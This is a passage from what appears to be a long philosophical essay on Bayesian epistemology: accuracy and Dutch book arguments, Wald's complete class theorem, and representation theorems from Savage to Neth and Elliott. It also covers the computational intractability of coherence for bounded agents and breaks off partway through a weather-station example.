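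Joyce's 2009 explanation was that, for any probability function, some body of evidence makes it the only rational response. If the penalty isn't strictly proper, there is some probability function by which another set of credences is expected to do at least as well as the function itself, so a person who had that function could rationally move away from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports that Hájek criticised the argument and that Richard Pettigrew defended it. The argument seems slightly biased towards probability functions. It guarantees that each of them is sometimes exactly right but gives no such guarantee for credences of 0.41 in each of three states, though whether such credences are rational is what the argument was supposed to settle.

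Strict propriety has other defences. Pettigrew's 2016 book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* relies on a link between accuracy and *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 60% of the days for which she gives rain a credence of 0.6. Ben Levinstein measures the accuracy of a credence by how useful it is across many practical decisions. This makes strict propriety easier to accept, but the argument then depends on practical decisions after all.

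Even when inaccuracy is measured by squared error, a person may have a reason to keep dominated credences. In an example from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Any credences that are more accurate than hers however the coin lands must change the 0.7. If she keeps the 0.7 and lowers the 0.6, she is less accurate when the coin lands tails, and if she raises the 0.6, she is less accurate when it lands heads. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 fit her evidence but don't dominate her current ones, so the reason to adopt them has to come from her evidence, not from a guarantee of greater accuracy.

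The accuracy theorem needs a continuum, since it lets credences take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent stores credences to one decimal place and, regarding the three kinds of weather alike, has a credence of 0.3 in each. Its credences sum to 0.9, and its penalty is 0.67 in every state. Credences of 1/3 would do slightly better, but the agent can't store them, and no other set of one-decimal credences does better in all three states. Raising one credence to 0.4 restores coherence but increases the penalty to 0.74 if either of the other two states occurs. But a bookmaker could buy the agent's three $1 bets for 90 cents and collect $1. To avoid this sure loss, the agent must price a bet on one kind of weather above the others, even though it regards all three alike and the accuracy argument gives it no reason to favor one.

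### Rules that nothing beats

Wald studied *decision rules*, which specify an act for each thing the agent might observe. Suppose the woman looks at the sky before she leaves. Dark clouds appear on 80% of wet mornings and 30% of dry ones. Suppose also that taking the umbrella has a utility of 8 on a dry day and 7 on a wet one, while leaving it has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 2 on a wet one. There are four possible rules, and each has one expected utility for dry days and another for wet days.

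| Rule | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Always take it | 8 | 7 |
| Take it if the clouds are dark | 9.4 | 6 |
| Never take it | 10 | 2 |
| Take it only if the sky is bright | 8.6 | 3 |

The last rule does worse than following the clouds in both states. Each of the other three is best for some *prior*, a probability over the states before any observation. "Never" is best if her prior for rain is below 0.13, "always" is best if it is above 0.58, and following the clouds is best in between.

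Wald's *complete class theorem* generalises this. If there are finitely many states and the agent can randomise among finitely many rules, every undominated rule maximises expected utility for some prior. Without randomisation, this can fail. Suppose three acts have utilities (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) in two states. Neither of the first two acts dominates the third, since each yields 0 in one state. But if the first state has prior probability p, the first two acts have expected utilities of 10p and 10(1 − p). At least one of these is 5 or more, so no prior makes the third act best. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the first two acts, she gets an expected utility of 5 in each state, so the third act is dominated and is no longer a counterexample.

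The proof uses a separating plane again, and *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) describes the geometry. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities in the states. Mixing rules at random adds all the weighted averages of these points. If x is an undominated rule, no point in the resulting set is better than x in every state, so a plane through x separates the set from the points that are. The plane's coefficients can't be negative, because the region of better points extends without limit as utility increases in any state. Dividing the coefficients by their sum gives a prior, and no rule has a higher expected utility than x under that prior.

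Conversely, any rule that is best for a prior giving every state positive probability is undominated, as *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) notes for the finite case. Both directions are harder to prove with infinitely many states. Some undominated rules are then only limits of rules that are best for a prior, and Wald had to assume a strong form of continuity, according to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016). So this theorem, unlike Savage's, is simplest in a finite world.

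The mixtures do reintroduce a continuum, because the proof allows every chance between 0 and 1, but a finite number of coin tosses is enough for any given problem. If no prior makes an act best, some mixture beats it in every state by a definite margin, so the mixture still beats the act in every state after a small enough change in the chances.

The value the theorem assigns to a mixture is more questionable. The cautious man, who judges acts by their worst consequence, may prefer (4, 4) to a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), because whichever act the coin selects could leave him with nothing. Valuing the mixture at 5 in both states again requires Anscombe and Aumann's assumption about known chances.

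### One prior for all choices

Being best for *some* prior is a weak condition, and a cautious man can usually meet it. In the original umbrella table he takes the umbrella, and so does an expected-utility maximiser whose probability for a dry day is low enough. The theorem doesn't require the prior to match his beliefs, or to stay the same from one decision to the next.

Suppose someone then offers him a bet that costs him 1 unit of utility if the day is dry and gains him 5 if it rains. He refuses, because he might lose. Refusing is best only for priors that give a dry day at least 5/6, but taking the umbrella is best only for priors that give it at most 2/3. No single prior fits both choices. If the utilities simply add up, he would have done better to make the opposite choice each time:

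| | Dry | Drizzle | Downpour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella, refuse the bet | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Leave the umbrella, accept the bet | 9 | 10 | 5 |

He can reply that if he had seen both decisions together, he would have compared worst cases of 4 and 5 and picked the second row. This is the bus passenger's reply again, that separate choices needn't add up to the choice one would make about the whole. But an agent with limited time can't consider all its decisions together, so it may still end up with a dominated combination. If the utilities of the decisions add up, and the agent maximises expected utility each time using the same prior, with some probability for every state, then its choices together also maximise expected utility, and no other combination dominates them. This may be the best reason so far for a bounded agent to be a Bayesian, since a single prior lets it make such decisions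 one at a time and still avoid dominated combinations. The argument doesn't settle which prior to use, however, and it doesn't cover decisions whose utilities interact.

### Planning what to believe

Choosing one of Wald's rules by its expected utility leads to the same acts as conditioning. The expected utility of a rule is a sum with one term for each possible observation, and the agent can maximise each term separately. So the best act after dark clouds is the one with the highest expected utility on her prior conditioned on dark clouds. If her prior for rain is 0.5, conditioning gives rain a probability of 0.73 if the clouds are dark and 0.22 if they are not, and she takes the umbrella only in the first case. An agent with an undominated rule therefore chooses as if she had a prior, conditioned it on the evidence and maximised expected utility. These are the three Bayesian norms, but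 the result describes only her acts, and she might have no credences at all.

There are arguments about credences too. David Lewis devised a Dutch book for updating, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Take the listener who responds to news of rain by treating drizzle and downpour as equally likely, and suppose he plans this in advance. His credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the news will raise his credence in drizzle to 0.5 instead of 0.6. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells him three bets at prices he considers fair:

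- $1 if it drizzles, for 30 cents;
- 60 cents if it stays dry, for 30 cents;
- 10 cents if it rains at all, for 5 cents.

He has paid 65 cents. If the day is dry, he gets 60 cents back. If he learns that it will rain, he wins 10 cents, and the bookmaker buys back the bet on drizzle for 50 cents, which is now his fair price. Either way, he loses 5 cents. However, as Bas van Fraassen pointed out, no such strategy works against someone who has no fixed plan and simply finds himself with new credences when he hears the news.

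Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, replace money with accuracy. They prove that if the penalty for inaccuracy is strictly proper, an agent expects the plan to condition to be more accurate than any other plan. On a wet day, by the listener's own earlier credences, conditioning has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48, and his plan has one of 0.50. But his plan does better if there is a downpour. The argument therefore needs the premise that agents should maximise expected utility, with accuracy as the utility, and a person who weighs risks differently could reject that premise.

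Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, do without that premise by adding the penalty for the credences a person has now to the penalty for those he plans to have later. Any plan that departs from conditioning then has a rival that is better in every state. Consider someone with credences of 15/30, 8/30 and 7/30 in dry, drizzle and downpour who plans to condition, which takes her to 8/15 and 7/15 if it rains. Scored on the three states, her totals beat the listener's by a small margin each time:

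| | Dry | Drizzle | Downpour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listener | 0.380 | 1.280 | 1.480 |
| The rival | 0.376 | 1.278 | 1.478 |

The rival has different present credences from the listener as well as a different plan, so the theorem counts against the listener's combination of credences and plan without showing which he should change. Pettigrew and Briggs draw a comparison with someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, then changes her mind and sells them at a small loss in the afternoon. A different pair of choices would have left her better off, but it doesn't follow that she was wrong to sell. They also admit that a sceptic can refuse to add up accuracy over time.

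All of these arguments for conditioning are about plans, and they assume that the agent can list the possible pieces of news beforehand as mutually exclusive possibilities, which can be hard to do. Suppose the woman's neighbour calls out "Rain!" only before a downpour and otherwise keeps quiet. If she conditions on "it will rain", her credence in a downpour rises from 0.2 to 0.4, but it should rise to 1. The encyclopedia cites Miriam Schoenfield's result that in such cases, the plan the agent expects to be most accurate is to condition on the fact that she received the news, not just on its content. To do this, the woman needs a model of her neighbour as well as of the weather.

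## Assigning probabilities to an agent that breaks the axioms

Dutch book and accuracy arguments start from credences an agent already has, whereas a representation theorem derives credences from preferences. The theorem therefore seems more useful for a real person, whose beliefs we can't observe directly, but there are objections to using it this way even in an infinite world where all of Savage's axioms hold.

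### Acting as if

The theorem guarantees a P and a U that reproduce the agent's preferences, but P need not describe what she believes. Meacham and Weisberg point out that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected-utility maximiser, suffers a blow to the head. It gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers another plan that would keep her safe. Because his preferences are unchanged, the theorem assigns him the same P and U, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

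The theorem doesn't prove that such a mind is impossible. It would be impossible if beliefs and desires had to produce matching preferences, which may be true but is a claim about psychology.

### Four descriptions of the same choices

Bradley worried that functions other than probabilities might reproduce an agent's preferences under some other rule of choice. *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (Zynda 2000) shows that they can. It replaces P with b = 9P + 1, which runs from 1 for an impossible event to 10 for a certain one. In the umbrella problem, the credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 5.5, 3.7 and 2.8. The function b isn't additive, because its value for rain is 5.5 while its values for drizzle and downpour add up to 6.5.

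Suppose the woman has these credences and follows a different rule. For each state she multiplies b by the utility of what she gets, subtracts that utility once, and adds up the results:

- Take the umbrella: (44 − 8) + (29.6 − 8) + (11.2 − 4) = 64.8
- Leave it at home: (55 − 10) + (18.5 − 5) + (0 − 0) = 58.5

These are nine times the acts' expected utilities, 7.2 and 6.5. The same is true of every other act, so her preferences are exactly those of an expected-utility maximiser.

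*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, an undated draft, collects more constructions of this kind. Two of them, applied to the umbrella example, give the last two rows of this table.

| Dry | Drizzle | Downpour | Rain | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | She maximises expected utility. |
| 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 5.5 | She follows Zynda's rule. |
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.25 | She starts from an act's worst utility and adds each step up, times the square root of her credence that she will get at least that much. |
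| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | She maximises expected utility, but consequences count 1.5 times as much on a dry day, 0.9 times in drizzle and 0.6 times in a downpour. |

In the third row, her credence in "dry or drizzle" is 0.64. Leaving the umbrella is then worth 0 + 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.5 = 6.5, as before. In the fourth row, it is also worth (15 + 4.5 + 0)/3 = 6.5.

The rows may describe the same person. Alan Hájek thinks Zynda's version conflicts with Probabilism, because the usual axioms define Probabilism and b breaks them. The draft argues in reply that credences are states of mind, not numbers, and that we can often represent one thing in several ways. For example, we could measure length on a scale where a rod of 2 metres gets the number 100, a rod of 3 metres gets 1,000, and the two laid end to end get 100,000. Lengths on this scale multiply instead of adding, but it represents the same lengths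 as the metre scale. In the same way, Zynda's b may be P in other units, with the rule of choice rewritten to match.

This seems right, and it makes the best-known example the least worrying. The last two rows are harder to dismiss as differences in notation. In one, the woman has weaker beliefs and gives good outcomes more weight than those beliefs warrant. In the other, she considers the three kinds of weather equally likely but cares most about what happens on dry days. These seem to be different states of mind, and we can't tell from her preferences which one she is in.

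*Constructivists* hold that credences only describe patterns in preferences, so all four rows are equivalent descriptions. *Realists* hold that credences are psychological states that help to cause preferences, so they need some reason to single out the first row.

### From description to norm

Meacham and Weisberg argue that the same gap defeats the argument from the axioms to the Bayesian norms. If our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, it follows only that we ought to be *representable* as expected-utility maximisers. Suppose that drinking the glass of whisky in front of him would maximise a man's expected utility, given his own beliefs and desires, but he pours it down the sink. He still meets the requirement if his preferences match those of some expected-utility maximiser who disapproves of alcohol.

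To close the gap, a Bayesian can add the premise that P and U describe the actual beliefs and desires of anyone they represent. If this is an empirical claim, no evidence supports it, because psychologists have never studied people who satisfy all the axioms. Ordinary people seem to violate them. For example, many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. If the premise is instead a definition of "degree of belief", it makes the norms empty, because anyone who has degrees of belief in that sense already complies with the norms, and the norms don't apply to anyone else.

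The theorem adds nothing if a Bayesian concludes only that we ought to act *as if* we maximised expected utility. For preferences, that amounts to satisfying the axioms, and the argument already assumes that we ought to satisfy them.

David Christensen tried to close the gap with a norm instead. He says that if you are more confident of B than of A, you ought to prefer winning a prize if B is true to winning the same prize if A is true. Meacham and Weisberg reply that any credences that rank events in the same order as P satisfy this norm. One example is 1/(1 − P) − 2, which gives the woman credences of 0, −0.57 and −0.75 in dry, drizzle and downpour.

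Christensen's norm and the axioms together still imply that her credences should rank events as a comparative probability does. Meacham and Weisberg find this uninteresting, because the conditions on the ranking are more plausible than the preference axioms used to derive them. In a finite world, those conditions are also too weak to imply Probabilism, as the racegoer example shows.

### Advice for people who don't need it

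Decision theorists would like to tell people to maximise expected utility relative to their own credences. But the philosopher Michael Resnik pointed out in 1987 that a representation theorem applies only to people with rich and orderly preferences, and "they will already prefer what it would advise them to prefer". If we calculate P and U from the woman's preferences among all 125 acts, those preferences already favour taking the umbrella, so advising her to take it tells her nothing new. If her preferences go in a circle, the theorem doesn't give us a P for her, so we can't calculate what to advise.

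A constructivist can reply that the only advice was to obey the axioms. This is little help to someone choosing at the front door, since any option maximises expected utility for some choice of P and U. A realist can reply that a person with circular preferences may still have credences. That makes the advice to maximise expected utility meaningful, but the standard theorems give no way to find out what those credences are. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran responds by developing a decision theory that doesn't start from preferences among uncertain acts.

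### Neth's test acts

Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, still starts from the agent's preferences but uses far fewer of them. Like Savage, he infers the agent's ranking of events from its preferences between bets, which he calls *test acts*. Each bet yields a better consequence if some event occurs and a worse one if it doesn't. Mistakes the agent makes about more complicated acts therefore don't affect the measurement.

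Two of his six axioms are Savage's P4 and P5 under other names. The others are:

- *Restricted Ordering*: for any two consequences, one better than the other, the agent's ranking of the test acts with those consequences is complete and transitive.
- *Certain Prize*: having the better consequence for certain is at least as good as any bet on it, and any such bet is at least as good as having the worse one for certain.
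- *Alternative Prize*: a preference between bets on X and on Y stays the same if both bets also pay on Z, where Z excludes X and Y.
- *Event Richness*: P6 holds for test acts, so adding any one part of a fine enough partition to Y never reverses a preference for betting on X over Y.

Neth proves that the axioms other than Event Richness hold exactly when the agent's ranking of events is a comparative probability. If Event Richness also holds, exactly one probability agrees with the ranking, and he derives it the way Savage did.

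To get this far, Savage assumed completeness over all acts and the sure-thing principle. In place of the full sure-thing principle, Neth needs only Alternative Prize, which amounts to the principle restricted to bets with the same two prizes. The umbrella model has 125 acts, which form 7,750 pairs. The axioms other than Event Richness concern only 280 of those pairs, because each of the ten pairs of consequences has eight bets, which form 28 pairs.

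### What the agent may get wrong

The agent may choose badly in the other 7,470 comparisons. She can satisfy all of Neth's axioms and still make the choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. She prefers $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She also prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the second preference means that 0.1 × U($5 million) is greater than 0.11 × U($1 million). Adding 0.89 × U($1 million) to both sides makes the first gamble better than the sure million, which contradicts her first preference. Neth doesn't defend these choices, but he argues that she presumably relied on her probabilities in making them, so it would be strange to conclude that she has none.

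She may also violate *stochastic dominance*, the principle that an act is at least as good as another if, for every consequence, it gives at least as high a probability of doing that well or better. Consider these lotteries:

| | $12 | $14 | $90 | $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 5% | 5% | none | 90% |
| Second lottery | 10% | none | 5% | 85% |

The first gamble dominates the second. It has a 95% chance of paying at least $14, compared with 90% for the second, and for every other amount its chance of paying at least that much is no lower. But Neth reports that most subjects in an experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete chose the second.

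Finally, the agent may be unable to compare most options. Someone may be unable to rank a life as a doctor against a life as a rock star, or one complicated investment portfolio against another. Neth requires only that the agent can compare two consequences. Ramsey's method of measuring beliefs by utilities needs consequences with arbitrarily fine gradations of value, so it doesn't work for an agent that distinguishes only between good and bad.

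The theorem still excludes many people. Someone who enjoys gambling may prefer a bet to having the prize for certain. The urn commenter violates Alternative Prize, and other people whose credences aren't additive may too. A person with no opinion on whether life on Mars is likelier than rain tomorrow violates Restricted Ordering. Neth leaves such people outside his project. He can't weaken these axioms further and still use the same method, because a ranking that violates them can't agree with any probability.

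For the people it covers, the theorem does answer Resnik. Neth's example is an urn of red, yellow and black marbles. Ann would rather win $1 on red than $1 on black, so she thinks red is likelier. By Alternative Prize, she must also think "red or yellow" likelier than "black or yellow". She now has to choose between these options:

| | Red | Yellow | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | $1 | $2 | $0 |
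| Second option | $0 | $2 | $1 |

The first option gives her a better chance of at least $1 and the same chance of $2, so we can tell her to take it. This advice goes beyond the axioms, which allow her to prefer the second option.

The example needs only Ann's ranking of events, not numbers, so it also works with three states. Neth makes the draw the first in an infinite sequence only to satisfy Event Richness. But dominance can't settle the choice between the umbrella and the raincoat, because the umbrella has the better chance of a utility of at least 8 and the coat has the better chance of at least 7. To advise the woman on that choice, we need both her probabilities and her utilities. Neth's theorem yields only the probabilities, and only if Event Richness holds.

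### What Event Richness contributes

Neth acknowledges that Event Richness, like P6, requires infinitely many states. He also accepts that a person can have probabilities about finitely many states, and says that a good replacement axiom that works in finite worlds would improve the theorem. In defence of Event Richness, he argues that every route to a unique probability needs some structure axiom. Some structure axioms allow finitely many states, but he finds them complicated and less intuitive than Savage's story about tossing a coin many times. Scott's cancellation conditions wouldn't serve his purpose either, because they don't guarantee the unique probability he wants.

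He doesn't claim that rationality requires anyone to divide events so finely. On the view he favours, an agent's comparative judgements are psychologically real, and numerical probabilities are a device for describing them. Event Richness is then a condition for describing those judgements with a single probability, not for having beliefs. He treats P5 similarly. A Zen monk who is indifferent among all consequences may well have beliefs, but nobody can measure them by offering him prizes.

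Zynda has a similar view of credences, and Meacham and Weisberg object that on this view we can't say that one event is *much* more likely than another. If you had to stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien, you would choose at once. You might hesitate if the choice were between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, presumably because your credences in those two are so close.

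The objection is strongest in finite worlds, because Neth has an answer to it in rich ones. In a rich world, drizzle is at least twice as likely as a downpour if it splits into two parts that are each at least as likely as a downpour, so the ranking already contains some information about how much likelier one event is than another. With three states, drizzle doesn't split, and the woman's ranking fits credences of 0.4 in drizzle and 0.1 in a downpour as well as it fits 0.3 and 0.2.

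Event Richness is also needed to guarantee that an agreeing probability exists, not just to select one from several, because the racegoer satisfies every other axiom in Neth's list and has no agreeing probability. Neth suggests that anyone who thinks his axioms are rationally required can read the theorem as an argument for Probabilism that doesn't presuppose or imply expected utility maximisation. But he also says that rationality doesn't require Event Richness, and without it the argument doesn't apply to the racegoer.

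### Credences that need not be probabilities

In *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, Elliott (2017) goes further and drops the requirement that the credences be probabilities. His agent may doubt logical truths, give an event a lower credence than one of its parts, and have opinions about only a limited set of propositions. He agrees with Meacham and Weisberg that existing theorems don't fit ordinary people, but thinks nobody has shown that a better one is impossible. He wants to explain what credences are, not to justify norms for them. He also doubts that preferences settle everything about credences, because people form them in response to perception and reasoning too.

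Elliott follows Ramsey in using gambles with two outcomes. If a gamble yields A when P is true and B when P is false, its utility is the agent's credence in P times the utility of A, plus the credence in not-P times the utility of B. The agent has to believe that A implies P and that B implies not-P. In a gamble on a downpour, for example, A could be "collecting my winnings on a downpour". This restriction avoids Savage's impossible acts. The axioms apply only to such gambles and their outcomes, so the agent may choose badly elsewhere.

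Suppose a man values bets on the weather as follows, where winning has a utility of 10 and losing a utility of 0.

| | Drizzle | Downpour | Dry | Rain | Not drizzle | Not a downpour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the bet | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Elliott's formula gives the agent credences of 0.3 in drizzle, 0.3 in a downpour and 0.5 in rain. These credences, like those Davidson and Suppes allowed, aren't additive, so Neth doesn't count Elliott's theorem as a way of assigning probabilities to irrational people.

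It is also hard to base advice on such credences. Telling the man to maximise expected utility doesn't settle how much a bet on rain is worth, because the bet is worth 5 if he treats rain as one event and 3 + 3 = 6 if he treats drizzle and downpour separately.

The ranking of these bets, however, is additive. Drizzle ties with a downpour, and dry weather ties with rain, so the only probability that agrees with the ranking gives 1/4 to drizzle, 1/4 to a downpour and 1/2 to dry weather. Someone who infers the man's beliefs from how he ranks bets, as Neth does, would conclude that his credence in a downpour is 1/4 and that he overvalues bets with small chances. Elliott's formula puts that credence at 0.3, on the assumption that he neither seeks nor avoids risk in these gambles. The man should change how he values bets if the first reading is correct, and his beliefs about the weather if the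 second is, but the values he puts on the bets don't show which one is.

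## Agents that cannot compute what coherence requires

Someone whose six bets on the weather are incoherent can find the problem by hand. Finding it soon gets much harder when many questions bear on one another, even in a finite world. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of ten friends will come to a party, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Those states give 2¹⁰²⁴ events, a number with 309 digits, and completeness requires the agent to compare every pair of them.

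An agent can store the probabilities of 1,023 states instead of every comparison, because those probabilities fix everything else. But thirty facts would take more than a billion numbers. In the 1980s AI researchers, Judea Pearl above all, developed a shorter format, the *Bayesian network*, which records only how likely each fact is given the few others it directly depends on. If no fact depends directly on more than two others, ten facts need at most 40 numbers and 300 facts at most 1,200. Any choice of these numbers between 0 and 1 defines a probability function, so an agent that answers every question correctly from its network is coherent, though working out the answers is the hard part.

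### Three hundred guests

Suppose a host invites 300 people and thinks each has an independent 50% chance of coming. Her family has made hundreds of demands, each about three guests, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Cleo stays away". Given these credences, coherence requires her credence that all the demands will be met to equal the number of combinations of guests that meet them all, divided by 2³⁰⁰. This is above zero exactly when at least one such combination exists.

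Finding out whether one exists is *NP-hard*. A fast method for doing so would lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems in scheduling, design and logic, but nobody has found a method that stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows. Gregory Cooper used this kind of construction in 1990 to prove that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard.

The host can estimate her credence by tossing coins to produce 1,000 guest lists and counting how many satisfy the demands. The estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the right credence, but this method fails when she has to condition on something improbable. Suppose she tosses one more coin, and a friend will ring her if it lands heads and the guests satisfy every demand, or if it lands tails and another 600 tosses all land heads. If the phone rings and no guest list satisfies the demands, her credence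 in heads should be 0. If even one list does, it should be almost 1, because one list in 2³⁰⁰ is vastly more likely than 600 heads in a row. So she could use any estimate guaranteed to be off by less than 1/2 to determine whether a suitable list exists.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the general result in 1993. If some widely held conjectures in computer science are true, no efficient method, even a randomized one, can guarantee an error below 1/2 for every conditional probability in every network. Always answering "1/2" already guarantees an error of at most 1/2.

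Cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian have often replied that the brain only approximates the calculation. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij objected in 2011 that this doesn't help, because the approximations are intractable too. They recommended looking for restrictions on the problems people face. Some restrictions make exact inference much faster. If the network's connections form a tree, it takes time roughly proportional to the number of facts.

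These results concern the worst case, and agents that have to answer from a given network. Coherence by itself is easy. A dogmatic host who is certain that all 300 guests will come can find her credence in any proposition by checking whether it holds when everybody comes. Her credences are all 0 or 1, and they obey the probability axioms. But if Bob calls to say he has a cold, she can't condition on the news, because she gave it probability zero. A host who gives probability 1/1,000 to each of 1,000 sampled lists is also coherent, and she can condition on some news, but not on anything that rules out all 1,000 lists. A bounded agent can't generally be coherent and also keep credences that reflect everything it knows about each guest.

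### Betting on a digit of √2

The host has to search for an answer that follows from what she already believes, but Savage's theory treats her as if she already had the answer. Savage conceded in 1967 that a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He suspected that changing the theory to account for this cost would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

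*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman 1999) describes a choice between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit isn't 1. Then the box is empty in no possible state, so Savage's framework treats it as equivalent to $200, and anyone who takes the $100 is making a mistake. An ordinary person would give each digit a credence of 1/10. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the box is worth $180 to her. Learning the digit first would let her take the $100 if the box is empty, which raises the expected value of her choice to $190. She should therefore pay up to $10 to have the digit computed, and take the box if the computation costs more. Savage's theory cannot represent this reasoning, because it treats her as already knowing the digit.

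In the same year as Savage's remark, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* that coherence should depend on what is possible as far as the person knows, rather than on what is logically possible. Her credences need to add up only for events that she knows exclude one another, and she needn't be certain of a theorem until she knows it. On this view, credences of 1/10 in each digit are coherent. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can still sell her a bet that is bound to lose, but he is then exploiting knowledge she lacks.

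This makes coherence much easier to achieve, perhaps too easy. The racegoer, whose four comparisons fit no probability, could say he hasn't noticed that every horse appears equally often on both sides of his table. He could check that in a minute, whereas finding the digit requires a computer program. Hacking's remedy therefore needs an account of when ignorance of logic is excusable. Richard Pettigrew has tried to give one, and keeps full logical omniscience as the standard for agents without limits on computation or storage.

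Lipman infers the agent's ignorance from her preferences. He gives three reasons against the obvious approach of adding impossible states to Savage's model, such as one in which the digit is 1. First, an agent who can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits would need at least 100,000 states, and so would have to compare far more acts than before. Second, some of the states would be absurd, such as one in which 200 times 1 isn't 200. Third, Savage's axioms would require her to have sensible preferences supposing that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b $10 more than c, and c $10 more than a.

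Lipman starts with finitely many genuine states and the agent's preferences after each piece of information she might receive. Suppose she takes a coat when she hears that it will be 15 degrees Celsius, but not when she hears that it will be 59 degrees Fahrenheit. The two reports are equivalent, so Lipman represents her behavior by adding a state in which one is true and the other isn't. He proves that, under mild conditions, a suitable set of states exists whenever her preferences after each piece of information have some numerical representation and her sense of which information tells her more is consistent. In particular, it must be transitive, so if A tells her B and B tells her C, then A must tell her C.

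That condition excludes an important type of bounded agent, as Lipman himself points out. Someone with time for only one step of a proof may get from A to B, or from B to C, but not from A to C.

The theorem would prove too little to justify Bayesian norms, because it fits nearly everyone. Neither the set of states nor the probability is unique. In his proof, Lipman gives all the non-null states equal probability, so a dry day and a downpour are equally likely however dark the clouds are. He puts everything else about the agent into imaginary consequences of her acts in the impossible states. Even an agent with perfect logic who violates the sure-thing principle, like the urn commenter, can count as maximising expected utility over the enlarged set. This flexibility is an advantage for Lipman's purpose, which was to give economists a convenient model of bounded agents.

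### Degrees of incoherence

Another response is to keep the ideal but require agents only to approximate it. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild complains that the ideal theory makes no interesting distinction between a careful planner and someone who lives by horoscopes, since both are incoherent and therefore irrational. A measure of incoherence would distinguish them.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.33 in each of three states, exactly one of which must occur. Her credences are incoherent because they sum to 0.99 instead of 1. We can measure the incoherence by the total change needed to remove it, 0.01, or by the straight-line distance to the nearest coherent credences (1/3 each), about 0.006. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane measured it by the sure loss in a Dutch book relative to the size of the stakes. If she sells a $1 bet on each state for 33 cents,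 she takes in 99 cents and pays out a dollar. She loses one cent on $3 of stakes, or a third of a cent per dollar.

These measures can disagree about who is closer to coherence. Someone with a credence of 0.00988 in each of a hundred states needs a larger total change than she does, 0.012, but his straight-line distance from coherence is smaller, at 0.0012.

Getting closer to an unattainable ideal isn't automatically better. Half a bridge, for example, is no better than no bridge for crossing a river. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel argues that approximate coherence brings part of the benefit of full coherence, provided the agent approaches it in the right way. If the woman raises all three credences to 0.332, her sure loss falls from 1 cent to 0.4 cents, and her squared error falls slightly whichever state occurs. The geometry behind the accuracy argument guarantees this drop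 in error, because the squared error in every state falls steadily along the straight line from incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones.

Other routes have no such guarantee. She could become fully coherent by raising just one credence to 0.34, but her penalty would then rise from 0.667 to 0.673 if either of the other states occurs. Following the straight line can also conflict with the evidence. The person with the trick coin had credences of 0.7 in heads, which matched the known chance, and 0.6 in tails. The straight line would take her towards 0.55 and 0.45, so she would give up her correct credence in heads.

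An agent may also be unable to find the nearest coherent credences. In 1988 George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou showed that deciding whether a list of credences fits any probability function is NP-hard. For example, if the host is certain that each of her family's demands will be met, her credences are coherent only if some guest list satisfies all of them. The same difficulty affects the proposal that incomplete opinions need only be coherently extendible. Under that proposal, she doesn't need 2¹⁰²⁴ opinions about ten guests, but she may still be unable to check whether a few hundred opinions can be extended coherently.

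### Judging the program

In 1995, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed assessing the program that produces an agent's beliefs and choices, rather than each belief and choice separately. A program is *boundedly optimal* for a given machine and environment if no other program that can run on that machine has higher expected utility in that environment. This definition accounts for limited memory because the program has to run on the machine, and for limited time because a program that thinks for too long will miss its chance to act.

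The best program may be incoherent. Suppose a small weather station gets one question a day, either "Will it rain?" or "Will there be a downpour?", and has time to read only one instrument before answering. Half of all days are dry, 30% have drizzle and 20% have a downpour. Dark clouds appear on 90% of wet days of either kind and on 10% of dry days. The barometer is low on 90% of days with a downpour and on 10% of other days. Conditioning on each reading gives these credences:

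| Reading | Rain | Downpour |
|---|---|---|
| Dark clouds | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Bright sky | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Low barometer | 0.81 | 0.69 |
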